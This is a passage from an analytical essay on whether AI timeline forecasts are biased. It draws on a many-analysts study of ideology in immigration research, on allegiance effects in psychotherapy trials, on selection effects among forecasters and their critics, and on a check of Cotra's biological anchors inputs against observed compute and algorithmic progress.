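Even so, ideology and all these adjustments together account for only about 7% of the variation in the estimates. Ideology can noticeably shift one group's average while most of the differences between individual estimates come from something else, especially when one of the groups has only nine teams. So the original conclusion, that researchers' characteristics explain little of the spread, can still hold even if the reanalysis is right.

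### How the first analysis could have hidden it

Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed the gap because it controlled for the modeling choices through which ideology affects results. Its regression included each team's view of immigration alongside many details of the team's statistical model. Suppose pro-immigration teams tend to pick a measure of immigration that produces higher estimates. Comparing only teams that picked the same measure would then show no difference between the camps, even though their views led them to pick different measures.

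The same thing could happen with timeline models. Modellers who expect AI soon might favour a short horizon length, the input that can move Cotra's date by decades. A comparison of only those modellers who chose the same horizon length would then find that expectations made little difference, because it would exclude the main way they affect the results.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because removing those controls doesn't produce the effect by itself. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) report a gap of 0.05 with no controls (standard error 0.03), which is not statistically significant. Controlling only for the teams' disciplines raises it to 0.10. So the finding also depends on the adjustment for discipline, which is what the critics attacked.

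To find out how ideology might have worked, Borjas and Breznau looked at five decisions:

- whether to combine the questions about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigrants as a share of the population or as a yearly flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

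These decisions mattered in combination, though no single one had much effect. The teams had used 58 combinations, and the two authors averaged all the estimates from each. The combinations that pro-immigration teams picked averaged 0.058 higher than those that anti-immigration teams picked, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. With another measure of ideology, the share is 54%.

These percentages are probably too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Those averages therefore reflect anything else unusual about the teams, which the calculation counts as an effect of the five decisions.

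The reviewers' scores in the table came from other participants, who read descriptions of the models without knowing who had designed them or what results they produced. The reviewers rated the moderate teams' designs highest and the pro-immigration teams' lowest, although the pro-immigration teams had the most statistical skill. Borjas and Breznau think ideology may have lowered the quality of the work, but they concede that the reviewers may just have rewarded conventional designs, and that an unconventional design can be closer to the truth.

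### The critics and the reply

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they depend on three questionable decisions. The most important is how Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by discipline. Many teams mixed disciplines, and some categories contained a single team. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams within the same category, so a team alone in its category has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Auspurg and Brüderl say this "effectively excluded" 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer significant.

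The other two decisions were how Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and how they weighted the estimates. Both choices differed from those in Breznau's earlier paper on the same data, and Auspurg and Brüderl found that going back to the earlier methods also removed the effect.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of the critics' case. They object that when an association is close to zero in the raw data and appears only after adjustment, it is often a sign of a badly specified model, unless someone can explain why the adjustment should reveal it. They ran 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect of ideology was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it.

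In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. Each side could be right about the four teams. The regression used all 1,253 estimates, so nobody deleted any data, and a narrow category may be deliberate. But a team with no comparison contributes nothing to the gap, whether or not anyone made a mistake. An earlier preprint of the comment called the four teams' data "excluded", and the later version is more accurate because it uses the word "effectively".

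The two sides also have rival counts. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, at a looser threshold than the usual 5%. Breznau told Dolan that they had modelled "nearly every possible alternative". That was too strong, because the 883 versions combine options that he and Borjas had chosen, and the critics tried others, including further ways of grouping disciplines and weighting teams. Neither count measures how likely the effect is to be real, because every version reuses the same 71 teams and running more of them adds little independent evidence.

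The remaining dispute is over whether to adjust for discipline at all and, if so, how to classify mixed teams. There is a reasonable case for adjusting, because sociologists and political scientists learn different methods and may also differ in their politics, which could mask an effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau still found a gap of 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028, when they used only the lead author's discipline. But they didn't specify in advance which adjustment was right, and the original experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias. They call their evidence exploratory.

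The study is therefore weak evidence that ideology shaped the results, but its critics have not shown that ideology had no effect. The confidence interval for the gap without controls runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, which is consistent with either no bias or a large one. Nine anti-immigration teams are too few to tell which is right, and some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views from the organisers.

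People on both sides have also used their opponents' histories against them. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) observe that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten published studies and found fault with every one, and suggest that this may be a sign of bias. But people who write critical comments tend to pick studies that already look shaky, so the record is less worrying than it would be if the two had picked studies at random.

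The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) dismisses the reanalysis because of Borjas. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, he lists errors that other economists found in Borjas's work and says the results always make immigration look worse. A record of errors in one direction is a fair reason for suspicion, and a better one than membership of a movement. But it doesn't help us classify a team of two sociologists and a political scientist. Smith also gives no weight to Borjas's co-author, who had helped run the original study, had concluded the opposite and expected the correlation to disappear. A finding that goes against a researcher's expectation deserves some extra credit, as does a forecast that goes against the forecaster's leaning.

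### Wanting a result and expecting it

The gap of 0.085 concerns what researchers wanted, or at least which policy they favoured, but critics mainly accuse timeline modellers of already expecting AI soon when they did the calculation. A person can expect a result without wanting it, as many people who fear advanced AI do.

The organisers of the immigration study also asked the researchers about their expectations. On a five-point scale, 55% thought immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, and 37% thought it has no effect. These beliefs were almost unrelated to the researchers' views on immigration law (correlation −0.08), so analysts can separate the researchers' expectations from their policy preferences.

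When Borjas and Breznau controlled for the share of each team that believed the hypothesis, the gap between the camps barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.084. In this regression, estimates were 0.011 lower for teams in which everyone believed the hypothesis than for teams in which no one did, with a standard error of 0.016. The difference is in the direction we would expect if researchers tended to find what they believed, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teams that believed the hypothesis were even about nine percentage points less likely to report a strongly negative effect, though this result is only marginally significant.

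The one study here that measured both expectations and preferences found no clear sign that expectations shaped results. Its data are still consistent with an effect of about −0.04, half the size of the disputed effect of preference. It was also a weak test, because few of the researchers strongly believed or disbelieved the hypothesis, and every team had just reproduced a study that found no effect. A modeller who has argued for years that AI will arrive by 2040 starts with a much firmer expectation than most of those researchers had.

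The measure of preference can also miss which result a researcher hopes for. A commenter under *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, so they would count as pro-immigration but hope for a negative estimate. Timeline modellers' hopes are just as hard to infer, since someone who fears AI might hope for a late date for everybody's sake, or for an early one that makes their own work look urgent.

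Unlike wishes, expectations can also contain information. Suppose a modeller's calculation alone would give 2070, but the modeller expected 2040 and adjusts the inputs until the answer is 2055. If the expectation came from good evidence that the model leaves out, 2055 may well be a better forecast than 2070. But a reader who already expects 2040 for the same reasons would be counting that evidence twice if they treated 2055 as independent confirmation.

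### Researchers who believe in a therapy

Research on psychotherapy is closer to the modellers' situation, because people who believe in a therapy run many of its trials. Psychologists call this belief researcher allegiance. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* defines it as personal confidence that a particular treatment is superior. This confidence is an expectation, but a researcher's career often depends on it.

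The appraisal covers 30 meta-analyses with 240 trials, and compares the trials that showed signs of allegiance with those that didn't. The odds ratio in favour of the preferred treatment was 1.31 times as large in the trials with allegiance, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. Suppose 40% of patients recover in the comparison group and 50% recover with the therapy when neutral researchers run the trial. An average allegiance effect would raise the reported recovery rate with the therapy to about 57%. The effect varied a good deal between meta-analyses, and it was not significant for cognitive behavioural therapy.

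One objection is that researchers may develop an allegiance to a therapy because they got good results with it, so allegiance and large effects would go together even if allegiance distorted nothing. The appraisal partly addresses this by comparing their trials with those of neutral researchers, who should also get good results if the therapy simply works well. But some researchers may deliver the therapy better than others, see better results for that reason, and grow more confident in it. And where reviewers judge allegiance from the wording of a published paper, the researchers wrote that wording after they knew the outcome. The figure of 1.31 is therefore an association, and an unknown part of it is bias.

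Allegiance can also affect a trial's design. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of humanistic therapies, found many trials in which the researchers favoured a rival treatment and did not provide a full, genuine version of the humanistic therapy. Even an honest analysis of such a trial can give a misleading answer. The review describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and advises against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

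### What carries over to timeline models

The experiments on immigration and therapy had data on the outcome in question, which timeline models lack. Most immigration estimates stayed near zero whatever the team thought, perhaps because the survey answers were consistent with little else. Nobody has observed the arrival of transformative AI, and a model's most influential inputs rest on judgement. A modeller's expectations could therefore affect the result more easily, though this doesn't prove that they did.

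Small leanings can add up even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose a modeller shifts six inputs that rest on judgment by a factor of three each, always toward an earlier date. Together, the shifts cut the estimated training requirement by a factor of 729 (3⁶). At the fastest growth rate in Cotra's projections, where a factor of ten corresponds to about 2.6 years, that makes the forecast date more than seven years earlier. If the six shifts had gone in random directions, the date would typically have moved by about three years. Borjas and Breznau's finding that combinations of decisions mattered more than single ones fits this pattern, if it holds up.

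There is randomised evidence that reviewers' leanings also affect their judgements. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks when the paper found that student activists had greater well-being than other students. In a 2022 experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. If AI forecasters behave the same way, a community will review a forecast more leniently when it finds the date plausible than when it finds the date surprising.

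Nobody can convert a gap of 0.085 in a regression on welfare attitudes, or an odds ratio of 1.31, into a number of years to add to Cotra's median. We also can't infer the direction of any bias in AI forecasts from these studies, since most of the judgement calls Cotra describes made her date later. Neither line of research covers who becomes an AI forecaster.

A many-analysts study of timelines could measure the effect of prior views directly. The organisers would recruit modellers with different expectations, record the date each expected, give them all the same evidence and ask each to build a model. The superforecasters whose answers went into Cotra's spreadsheet provided a small part of such a test, for three inputs. Psychotherapy researchers have an easier safeguard, a trial in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the comparison. Two modellers who disagree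 about AI could do something similar by agreeing on the inputs before either calculates a date.

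## Were the forecasters, or their critics, selected for their views?

The organisers of the immigration study gave every researcher the same task, so they could compare researchers who disagreed. AI forecasters choose their own task. Someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a year calculating when it will arrive, so many of the people who do the calculation probably expected an early date before they began. Published forecasts could therefore lean early even if every forecaster reasoned well.

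A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the conclusion affects which people or arguments we see. It could arise here in at least three ways: people decide whether to enter the field, employers and funders decide whom to pay, and writers decide which arguments to work on and repeat.

### Who enters the field

In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median respondent put even odds on AGI by 2033. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it. People who worry about today's AI but not about AGI often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". A survey of AI ethicists might well give a much later date.

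AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated analysis now mainly of historical interest, tried to estimate how much this selection matters. It used predictions that MIRI had gathered when AGI research was a small specialty within AI. The median person working on AGI gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside AI, though those samples were small.

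AI Impacts reasons that the date a person forecasts depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism about technology. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so experts will give earlier dates than random members of the public would if they became equally well informed.

Selection can distort the overall picture because we don't hear from each group in proportion to its size. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. If AGI researchers were a tenth of the field and expected AGI in 2040, while everyone else expected it in 2060, the average for the whole field would be 2058. If selection explained the whole gap, a reader who heard only from AGI researchers would get a date 18 years too early, and one who heard only from the others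 would get a date 2 years too late. This is why AI Impacts thinks most of the bias is in the smaller group, and treats the two-decade gap as roughly the upper limit on that bias.

AI Impacts says the argument applies only where predictions rest on personal judgement, not where they come from an explicit procedure that others can check for selection bias. Cotra's model uses both, so selection could have affected her estimate of horizon length but hardly her count of synapses.

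Surveys can also miss sceptics who refuse to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey from the early 2010s on when machines would match people at most jobs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". The organisers picked 28 people at random from those who hadn't replied and sent them personal emails pressing them to answer. Of the three who did, two expected such machines earlier than their group's average, and the third gave a date between the group's median and its mean. These answers don't suggest that the people who hadn't replied were more sceptical, but the other 25 stayed silent, and anyone as dismissive as Dreyfus was presumably among them.

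### Believers who join and joiners who learn

AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the two-decade gap, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether it does. In one hypothetical world, some students expect AGI in 2040 and others in 2060 before any of them know much about it. The 2040 students go into AGI research, the others go into the rest of AI, and nobody changes their mind. In a second world, every student expects 2060, and chance decides who goes into AGI research, where they learn things that move them to 2040. A survey of working researchers would find the same gap in both worlds, but an outsider should ignore it in the first and adopt the AGI researchers' date in the second.

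To tell whether people already held their views when they joined or formed them afterwards, someone would have to ask for their forecast dates before they joined and again years later, including those who had left. Say ten students join expecting 2060, and after a few years five expect 2040 and five expect 2080. The five who expect 2080 lose interest and leave. A survey of only those who stayed would show that their forecasts had all become twenty years earlier, although the average for the original ten hadn't changed.

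Even a complete follow-up couldn't show whether people had learned or conformed. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has written about his unease with the AI safety community, noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He took this as a sign of social pressure, which it may be, but they may also have met people with better arguments. An experimenter could test this by giving the same arguments to randomly chosen people who stay at home. If their views change as much as those of the people who relocated, the arguments are enough to explain the change.

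Nobody seems to have run either study on AI forecasters, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows the same individuals over time. It explains that an average can change merely because different people are forecasting, whereas a change in one person's forecast means that person changed their mind. The forecasters it follows generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in 2026. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project were among those who moved later in 2025, the year they published *AI 2027*. People selected for a fixed belief in short timelines wouldn't do that. The forecasters did tend to move together, though, which could mean that they were reacting to the same news or to one another.

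The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a better comparison, because it covers two groups selected in different ways. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the more sceptical superforecasters' average rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89. That looks more like people responding to evidence than like an effect of how each group was selected, though it doesn't show which group started closer to the truth.

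### Who gets paid, and what they feel able to say

A forecasting organisation that hires only people who expect AGI soon will produce forecasts that AGI is coming soon. An organisation can also select for views by accident, for example by expecting staff not to leave and found AI companies. That expectation is about conduct, but it will mostly deter people who think faster AI would be harmless, and they may also disagree about when AGI will arrive.

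In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that money and social pressure were pushing people towards short timelines. Her main evidence was historical. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it more than a billion euros. When Japan began a large AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to win government support, according to colleagues who spoke privately to a newspaper ten years later. Taylor also described how the field treats its critics. Dreyfus recalled that AI researchers at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me" after he attacked their work in 1965. More recently, leading researchers told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that he shouldn't criticise current methods unless he had something better to offer. Taylor observed that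 a critic can meet that demand only by proposing another route to AGI, which would give people another reason to think AGI is coming.

Alexander disagreed in the comments. He thought it unfair to call honest but biased reasoning a scam, as Taylor had. He accepted that businesses are probably too optimistic, but said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits. His best objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines. If we could find such examples whether or not the overall bias was towards early dates, they aren't evidence that it was. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts let each side present its case separately.

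Both of them had a point. Taylor's examples are useful because they show that people have exaggerated AI's prospects for financial gain. But they don't show how often others played those prospects down to protect their reputations, so they aren't enough to reach a conclusion.

Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that comes close to this, though on another subject, the chance that people will create computers with minds of their own. The organisers asked participants for their own estimates and for a guess at their peers' estimates. Experts on AI research and policy guessed on average that their group's median would be 32%, when it was 50%. One explanation is that professional pressure stops people from admitting to short timelines, so everyone underestimates how common they are. Another is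 that people with short timelines were more likely to take the survey, and participants didn't allow for this when guessing. The results fit both explanations, but if the first is right, these experts were under pressure in the opposite direction from the one Taylor described.

Secrecy also complicates the question. Taylor wrote that a respected figure in AI risk had discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about timelines, in case they sped up AI development. The people near Open Philanthropy who insisted on secrecy in 2018 reportedly had a similar fear. If people kept their reasons for expecting AI soon to themselves, the public arguments would have favored later dates. Taylor suspected that the secret reasons weren't any good, but outsiders couldn't check.

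### Which arguments people look for

Sempere's main worry, set out in 2023, was about the selection of arguments more than of people. He wrote that a small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against. He was discussing estimates of catastrophe, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but the same imbalance could also affect estimates of when AGI will arrive.

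For example, there might be ten good arguments on each side of a question. A hundred people look for arguments in favour and find eight, while a handful of critics look for arguments against and find two. A fair-minded newcomer who reads everything will be convinced by the side with eight, even though the difference reflects how hard each side looked and not how many good arguments it has.

One member of Sempere's forecasting group compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so its defenders have a ready answer to every common objection and feel that they win the debates. Someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd usually works on something else. That person will give poor reasons if asked on the spot, but might have made a strong case after years of work on it.

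The same person then pointed out, as a counterexample, that supporters of evolution also have ready answers to every creationist objection, and they are right. We would expect lopsided effort around any new idea that only its supporters take seriously, whether or not it is true. So the number of surviving arguments on one side is poor evidence, but this doesn't weaken any individual argument, and a reader can still check each one. Sempere himself did not dismiss the risk, and put the probability of doom at about 10%. He also warned that he was partly reacting to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody held any longer.

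It is harder to say which way this filter pushed timeline models. People who want to warn others about AI have a reason to look for arguments that advanced AI is close. But Cotra's model left out AI's help with AI research, which is a reason to expect an earlier date.

One remedy is to pay people to look for the missing arguments, as Open Philanthropy did with a contest that offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. According to Yudkowsky, in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, all of the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. To someone with Sempere's worry, this looks like Open Philanthropy paying for criticism that its community had failed to produce, but Yudkowsky thought it was rewarding the only kind of disagreement it was comfortable with.

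### The charge that the dates were too late

The contest is a small part of Yudkowsky's case that Open Philanthropy let late dates, reached by bad reasoning, determine its funding. He also blames effective altruists in Oxford. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone who expected AI in less than thirty years had real power over large sums, and said that internal debates and party invitations wouldn't count. He was also unimpressed that the foundation had publicly put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10%. He compared this to a passenger in an expensive suit who stands up on a sinking ship and announces a 10% chance that it will sink within the week, while someone else is directing people to the lifeboats.

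The person who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, answered that the 10% had been a reason for urgency. He had spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepts that his old dates may have been a bad forecast, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he doesn't think a bad forecast proves that the decisions made at the time were wrong. A trader can make good trades without forecasting the share price precisely, by choosing trades that do well across many outcomes.

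Another commenter estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work on earlier and more dangerous scenarios than those Yudkowsky attributes to it. In 2016 the foundation said it wouldn't have given AI such high priority without at least a 10% chance of AGI within twenty years. A funder that planned only for AI more than thirty years away would have made very different grants.

These replies are persuasive on grants, although they come mostly from people who were close to the foundation. Yudkowsky also made a claim about research, which the replies do less to answer. He thinks a funder who expects AI to arrive late gets papers that suit that belief, partly because of whom it funds and partly because researchers know "where their bread is buttered". Taylor describes nearly the same mechanism working in the opposite direction.

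Yudkowsky gave the superforecasters as an example, since Open Philanthropy had funded work with them and their AI forecasts turned out to be far too slow. A commenter replied that they had disagreed with the foundation, and would have come much closer to its view if they had been trying to please it. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had already forecast $1 billion for 2025. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation may have signalled that it wanted disagreement in that direction. The commenter answered that one could just as easily tell the opposite story, and that the superforecasters had probably just underestimated AI, like most people. As support, the commenter cited another set of slow forecasts, commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt then said that Open Philanthropy had paid for those too.

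Yudkowsky's theory has the same weakness as Taylor's essay. If agreement with the funder shows that people are conforming, and disagreement shows that they are conforming to a hidden wish, then nothing the superforecasters said could count against the theory. Yudkowsky partly conceded, and moved towards thinking that the superforecasters had given an honest but terrible forecast.

### Is there a single community prior?

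Taylor and Yudkowsky made opposite accusations of bias about overlapping circles. The accusations can both be true, because the two had different people in mind and wrote six years apart. But each inferred the direction of the bias by comparing other people's dates with their own. Taylor saw no good technical case for AGI within twenty years and looked for pressures towards early dates, while Yudkowsky thought thirty years was too long and looked for pressures towards late ones. A reader who doesn't already share one of these views can learn from them that funders and friends can influence forecasts, but not which way to correct the forecasts.

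The groups are also hard to define. When Yudkowsky blamed "Oxford EA", a participant asked whom he meant, having met people in Oxford with a wide range of views, including that AI was coming soon and would be very deadly. Yudkowsky named the philosopher Will MacAskill as an example. Others then discussed whether Nick Bostrom, probably Oxford's best-known writer on the dangers of AI, should count as part of the group.

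Even people who used the same model disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with the value he believed and got a median of about 2030, some twenty years earlier than Cotra's. Yudkowsky asked why, if one method can give both dates, people don't just admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo thought the model had changed his own intuitions, but agreed that people generally tend to fit models to what they already believe. At the slower end, *Views on when AGI comes*, which thanks Kokotajlo for conversations on the subject, says AGI isn't very likely very soon and calls for more people to prepare for it arriving in 20 or 50 years.

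These people agree more on a minimum probability of transformative AI than on a date for it. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he could sympathise with someone who gave it a 40% or 50% chance by 2036, but would struggle to understand a figure below 10%. Few people in these circles seem to think it very unlikely this century, whereas the median superforecaster in 2022 gave it less than a 4% chance by 2070. A critic who wants to discount the community's prior would do better to challenge the basis for this minimum than to attack a median, since the group doesn't share one.

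Forecasts are still far apart in late 2026. Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give dates around the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project's new forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), are decades earlier.

| | Panel's experts | Panel's superforecasters | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | April–May 2026 | November 2026 |
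| Milestone | Commercial AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost of human labour | The same | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Condition | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists (80% likely) | The same (80% likely) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
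| Forecast | Median of 2050 | Median of 2047 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The dates can't simply be subtracted from one another because they refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires more skill, while the panel's requires a product on sale, at a limited cost, that most panelists recognise as AGI. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplied by the 80% chance that it does, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. They don't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so the disagreement is even wider than the published medians suggest.

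Some of the difference may be due to timing. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason they changed their forecast was a recent report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The panel answered in the spring, before this evidence existed. Three months before the update, even that forecaster gave only a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it likely in 2027. Selection can't explain that change, because the forecasters were largely the same people. It might still help explain why they moved so far on an estimate that METR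 itself hedged, saying that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace wouldn't be surprising.

### Sceptics have filters too

The panel's superforecasters earned that title through unusual accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so they weren't selected for their views on AI. This makes them a valuable check on people who entered the field because they expected AGI. But a forecaster can do well at geopolitics by predicting that dramatic events won't happen, since most feared wars and coups don't. Yudkowsky suspects that the superforecasters carried this habit over to AI, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than AI experts did. Any such habit can't be very rigid, though, since their median forecast for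 AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'.

Concern for reputation affects which views academics express. One commenter in the Open Philanthropy discussion repeated hearsay that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks when the foundation's staff asked them about funding AI research, and that the staff worried about being associated with it. The commenter also cited the foundation's grant report, according to which the foundation could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure partly for the signal it would send. A young academic who saw that reaction would have had a good reason to keep quiet about short timelines. Dreyfus's colleagues had exerted the opposite pressure fifty years earlier, so the pressure evidently depends on the time and the department.

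Professional training also filters for certain views. An economist learns that businesses took decades to make full use of electricity, and expects AI to spread slowly too. That may be real knowledge, or people who doubt grand claims about technology may be more likely to become economists. The same uncertainty applies to AGI researchers, and outsiders have no better data to resolve it. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, one participant expected social scientists to be too sceptical, but also expected the less sceptical ones to be more likely to take the survey. Those two effects would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

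Career changes can filter both forecasters and their critics by their views. Economists who become convinced that transformative AI is near may well go to work on it, at an AI company or a safety organisation. Critics will then count them as part of the AI community, and the remaining economists will look united in their doubt. The AI community likewise loses people who stop believing that transformative AI is near and return to other work.

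### What a consistent discount would require

Someone who discounts Cotra's forecast because of selection is claiming that some people we don't hear from know enough for their views to count and expect later dates than the people we do hear from. Most of the public doesn't know enough, because they have never looked into the question. This weakens AI Impacts' argument that most of the bias lies in the smaller group. If the larger group expects late dates mostly by default, without having examined the question, its size is no reason to trust it. The right comparison is with people who started with no view and then studied the subject, but nobody has surveyed them.

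Until somebody measures how selection has shifted the forecasts, it is a reason to give less weight to agreement within either camp, because the members' views are not independent, but not a reason to add or subtract years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites AI Impacts and warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. A reader who applies that warning to AI researchers has to apply an equivalent one to a panel of economists, unless evidence shows that economists are less strongly selected for their views.

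People who expect AI soon would have to stop arguing that everyone who has studied the question agrees with them, or show that many people who began as sceptics changed their minds. They could also publish new staff's first-day forecasts of when AI will arrive, and keep asking people for forecasts after they leave. Sceptics would have to stop treating their colleagues' lack of interest as a considered judgement. They would also have to give their own probabilities and dates, because readers can't discount or credit critics on the same terms as Cotra if those critics never make a forecast.

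## What does these forecasters' record show?

Nobody has measured how far selection shifted the forecasts of AI enthusiasts or sceptics, but readers can compare old forecasts with what happened. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the comparison is incomplete. Readers can still check how forecasters did on nearer-term questions, which way they revised their dates, and whether their models' inputs were right.

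These checks measure different things. Someone may predict next year's benchmark scores well and still have no idea what will happen in 2045. Revisions show whether a forecaster reacts to news too slowly or too strongly. A forecaster who expects to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they react too slowly, and a date that keeps swinging back and forth suggests they overreact. For a timeline model, the inputs are the most useful check, because its maker wrote them down in advance and other people can measure them.

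Even the arrival of transformative AI would not fully settle whose inputs were best. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) reports that Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, or about 3% with some of the superforecasters' inputs. Kokotajlo's inputs, with their median of about 2030, gave roughly 50%. If transformative AI came by 2030, Kokotajlo's version would have given that outcome about six times the probability that Cotra's did, and Cotra's nearly three times that of the superforecasters' version. That would be a good reason to prefer one set of inputs to another, but not proof, because outcomes with an 8% chance sometimes happen.

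### How biological anchors' inputs turned out

Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The comparison comes from John Crox's report card on Davidson's model. The figures below are yearly multiples, so 3.0 means a quantity triples every year. Alexander gives all of them except the 2.8, which follows from the two numbers beneath it.

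| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the leading systems | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came close on computation and more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 32% more computation each year, and Crox puts the real figure at 35–60%. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which may have been somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million to train. Neither modeller allowed for training runs getting longer, which added to the growth in computation.

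Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. According to Cotra's main source, the computation needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Later research showed that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks. By 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while work at the frontier had much more room for improvement.

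Cotra also slowed the published rate, for reasons she explained at the time. The paper's rate was equivalent to multiplying by about 1.7 a year, she used about 1.3, and the observed figure was 3.0. So roughly 30% of the error came from her adjustment and the rest from the paper's rate. The adjustment was the part that depended on her judgement, and it made the forecast later.

Alexander concludes that correcting two inputs, the growth of computation and of algorithmic efficiency, would have produced a forecast that still looked prescient six years later. He cites Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which gives AGI in about 2030. This overstates the effect of the two corrections. With Epoch AI's measured growth rates alone, the date in Crox's version moves from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5%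 of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to ground in data. That estimate cuts the model's training requirement by a factor of about 5,000, so the requirement still depends on judgement, as it did in 2020.

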